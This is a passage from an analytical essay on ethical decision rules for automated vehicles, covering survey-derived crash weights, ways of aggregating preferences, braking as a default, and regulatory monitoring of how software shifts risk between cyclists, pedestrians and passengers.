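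The team began with criteria from medical ethics, where doctors also have to decide who gets scarce help. In an earlier study, *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people to rate how relevant each criterion was and to suggest others. The later study kept the five rated most relevant: physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility for the danger, the legality of the car's action, and "fair innings", meaning how much of a full life the victim has already had. It also added environmental harm, which participants had proposed.

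Eighty-nine people then took part in a choice experiment, and the researchers excluded two who failed attention checks. Each participant read descriptions of 24 dilemmas. For each dilemma, they could choose one of two actions or have the car take no action. They chose no action only 3.4% of the time.

The resulting function works in two stages. If one action would cause at most a minor injury and the other a serious injury or death, the car takes the less harmful one. If both fall in the same category, the car compares their total scores. A difference of one point means that people were about 2.7 times as likely to choose the higher-scoring action as the other. These are some of the differences for serious crashes:

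| Difference between two actions | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Severe rather than moderate psychological harm | −0.55 |
| Death rather than serious injury | −1.15 |
| Victim who has lived part of their life rather than all of it | −1.77 |
| Severe traffic violation by the car rather than none | −1.87 |
| Victim not responsible for the danger rather than fully responsible | −1.90 |

If everything else is equal, a car using these weights will obey every traffic rule and kill a pedestrian rather than break a rule and leave the same pedestrian seriously injured. The death lowers the score by 1.15, but even the mildest violation lowers it by at least 1.24.

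The participants almost certainly didn't want this. All of them said that a car should always consider physical harm, while only 13% said the same about legality. The estimates are more likely at fault, because several weights overlap and the serious crashes provided only 837 choices. Gros and colleagues later removed or merged some overlapping weights, so their simplified model might behave differently. Anyone who takes weights from a survey should test the formula on simple cases like this one before using it in a car.

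Some other limits matter to a regulator:

- **Accuracy.** The simplified model correctly predicted 63.8% of choices between the two actions, and guessing would get about 50% right.
- **Agreement.** On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, participants scored 0.29. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions.
- **Missing criteria.** The number of people at risk was not a separate criterion, although it is one of the strongest public preferences in other surveys.
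- **Legality.** The weight for "fair innings" favours younger victims, so German and EU law would not allow a car to use it when a risk to life is unavoidable.

Gros and colleagues present the function as a first step towards a finished system for a car. The function's main advantage is that critics can see the weights and object to them, which they could not do if a neural network had learned the same preferences from recorded driving.

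### Whose preferences the average represents

The Dutch participants came from a university campus, and 80% of them were between 18 and 24. Only 8% mainly travelled by car, while 36% cycled. A sample of suburban commuters might have produced different weights.

The method of combining people's answers also matters. Suppose 80 of 100 people mostly drive and want *w* to be 0.8, while the other 20 mostly cycle and want it to be 2. The average is 1.04, so the car would follow Program A. But a majority wants a weight below 1, so a vote would select Program B, and 19 cyclists would die instead of 5. Both methods count everyone's answer equally, but the average gives more influence to people with extreme views, and a vote can ignore a minority completely, even if its members bear most of the risk.

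An early proposal, *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu and colleagues, 2017), used answers from the Moral Machine to model people's preferences, so that a new dilemma could be decided by a vote among their predicted choices. Later work, such as *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022), examined different voting rules for combining the preferences. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects to the approach itself, because the cars would inherit the respondents' biases. Designers could leave out race to prevent this, but that would be an ethical choice of their own, and the result would no longer simply reflect what people prefer.

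*Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) proposes a design that protects individuals better. Every road user has a claim on the car not to be harmed, and the claim is stronger if the injury would be worse. The car acts on the strongest claim and does not add claims together. Suppose that staying on course would seriously injure three people and swerving would kill one. If a death counts as two serious injuries, a car that adds up the harm will swerve. A car that follows Evans and colleagues' design will stay on course, because the person who would die has the strongest claim.

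A lone cyclist would therefore be less likely to be hit just for being outnumbered, but the car would sometimes cause more harm in total, which most people do not want. The design also lets its users adjust people's claims for features such as age or being the car's passenger, so it does not prevent prejudice by itself. Evans and colleagues note that the German Ethics Commission's rules seem to allow little more than distinguishing between types of road user, such as cyclists and pedestrians.

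Gros and colleagues suggest in an earlier study that a governing body or legislature should appoint the people whose values go into the formula. That would be more legitimate than recruiting them with posters on a campus. But a representative sample will still contain few wheelchair users or motorcyclists, so guaranteeing each group a minimum gain would protect them better than adding a few more of their members to the survey.

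### Braking as the default

A car would need these weights less often in an emergency if it braked. Hölzer argues that braking should be the default response to an imminent crash. To justify a swerve, the car has to predict the danger the swerve will create, including to people its sensors have missed, and other drivers may react unpredictably. If the car leaves the road, it may also lose grip, hit an obstacle or roll over. Hölzer adds that most real dilemmas would probably begin with somebody breaking the law, and that it seems wrong to make a law-abiding bystander suffer for that.

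Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, but wrote the article as a doctoral student and says its views are personal. A braking rule would suit a manufacturer, because it is easier to test and to defend in court than a rule about whom to hit. The argument is still good. A braking rule fits UN Regulation 157, which allows a swerve only if it is at least as safe as braking and causes no other collision. The rule also has some public support, since inaction was the most popular impartial rule in the survey by Paulo and colleagues, and braking does more good than inaction because it slows the impact.

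In some cases, though, swerving is clearly safer. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. Even if the car brakes at once, at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 12 metres to stop and will hit the pedestrian at about 21 km/h. If the next lane is empty and the car has a clear view of it, steering into that lane while braking might avoid the collision. Hitting the pedestrian just to follow a default would be hard to justify.

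Hölzer's argument allows this exception because it rests on uncertainty, and there is little uncertainty about an empty lane. A regulator could write a testable rule that lets the car swerve only if nobody is in its new path and swerving is safer than braking even on a pessimistic estimate. Suppose braking carries a 20% risk of serious injury, and tests have shown that the true risk of swerving can be up to five times the car's estimate. If the car estimates a 1% risk from swerving, the true risk could be as high as 5%, so it may swerve, but if it estimates 10%, the true risk could be 50%, so it must brake. The safety margin would shrink as the car's predictions improved.

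A few cases need their own rules. In the earlier example of a mother and child, both die if the car stays on course, so a car that cannot stop in time should steer to save one of them. A default of braking is also useless when the brakes have failed, as in many of the dilemmas that researchers put to the public. Braking can also shift risk onto other people, such as the standing bus passengers in the Ethical Roads exercise.

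The default does not help with ordinary driving either. A car that passes between a truck and a cyclist has no emergency to brake for, so its software still needs a weight or a minimum gain for each group.

### Monitoring and revising the rule

A rule that looked fair in simulation may not work that way on the road. The total number of crashes would not reveal the problem, as Programs A and B show. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* makes a similar case against judging cars by net harm alone, and adds legal, regulatory and wider ethical considerations. To find out whether a rule shifts risk unfairly, a regulator would need to know:

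- how badly each person was hurt and how they were travelling, not just the worst injury in each crash;
- how often the cars passed cyclists and pedestrians, because injuries also fall if people stop cycling on streets where they feel unsafe;
- the same figures for human drivers on the same roads;
- which version of the software each car was using.

The clearest warning would be if passenger injuries fell after a software update while cyclist injuries per overtake rose. If the rise came mainly where cars passed between cyclists and trucks, the likely cause would be how the planner divides risk.

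Deaths are too rare to give an early warning. Suppose a regulator does not know whether a fleet is running Program A or Program B. After a tenth of the driving in the example, it should expect 0.5 cyclist deaths under A and 1.9 under B. The chance of seeing no cyclist deaths is 61% under A and 15% under B, so seeing none would be some evidence for A but not enough to rule out B. Near misses and passing distances can be recorded much more often, so they would show the difference sooner. The regulator can also look for some problems before the cars go on the road. Hölzer warns that unequal treatment can stay hidden unless companies report test results separately for groups such as people of different sizes or skin tones.

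Regulators cannot always get this information. In the United States, experts and policy-makers disagree about how much safety data companies should have to disclose, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). Cities also share responsibility for the cars with the federal and state governments, so no single authority has all the figures and a shift in risk could go unnoticed.

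Gros and colleagues propose a continuous cycle of revision that links governance, design, development and operation. They plan to show people simulated decisions and the reasons for them, and to change the formula if people consistently disagree. That would be a good way to find mistakes like the excessive weight on traffic violations. But Huang's experiment suggested that people's views may shift towards whatever the law already requires, so their approval of the current rule does not by itself show that it is fair.

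Different bodies should be responsible for different changes. A manufacturer should fix a faulty sensor immediately, without waiting for a public debate. The regulator should publish the figures for each group and order a correction if one group's gain falls below the minimum. The legislature, or a body that answers to it, should set the minimum and any weights, because these determine who bears the risk.

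Companies should also have to report any change to the weights, however small. In the example, lowering *w* from 1.1 to 0.9 would switch the whole fleet from Program A to Program B, raising cyclist deaths from 5 to 19 while total deaths stayed at 20.
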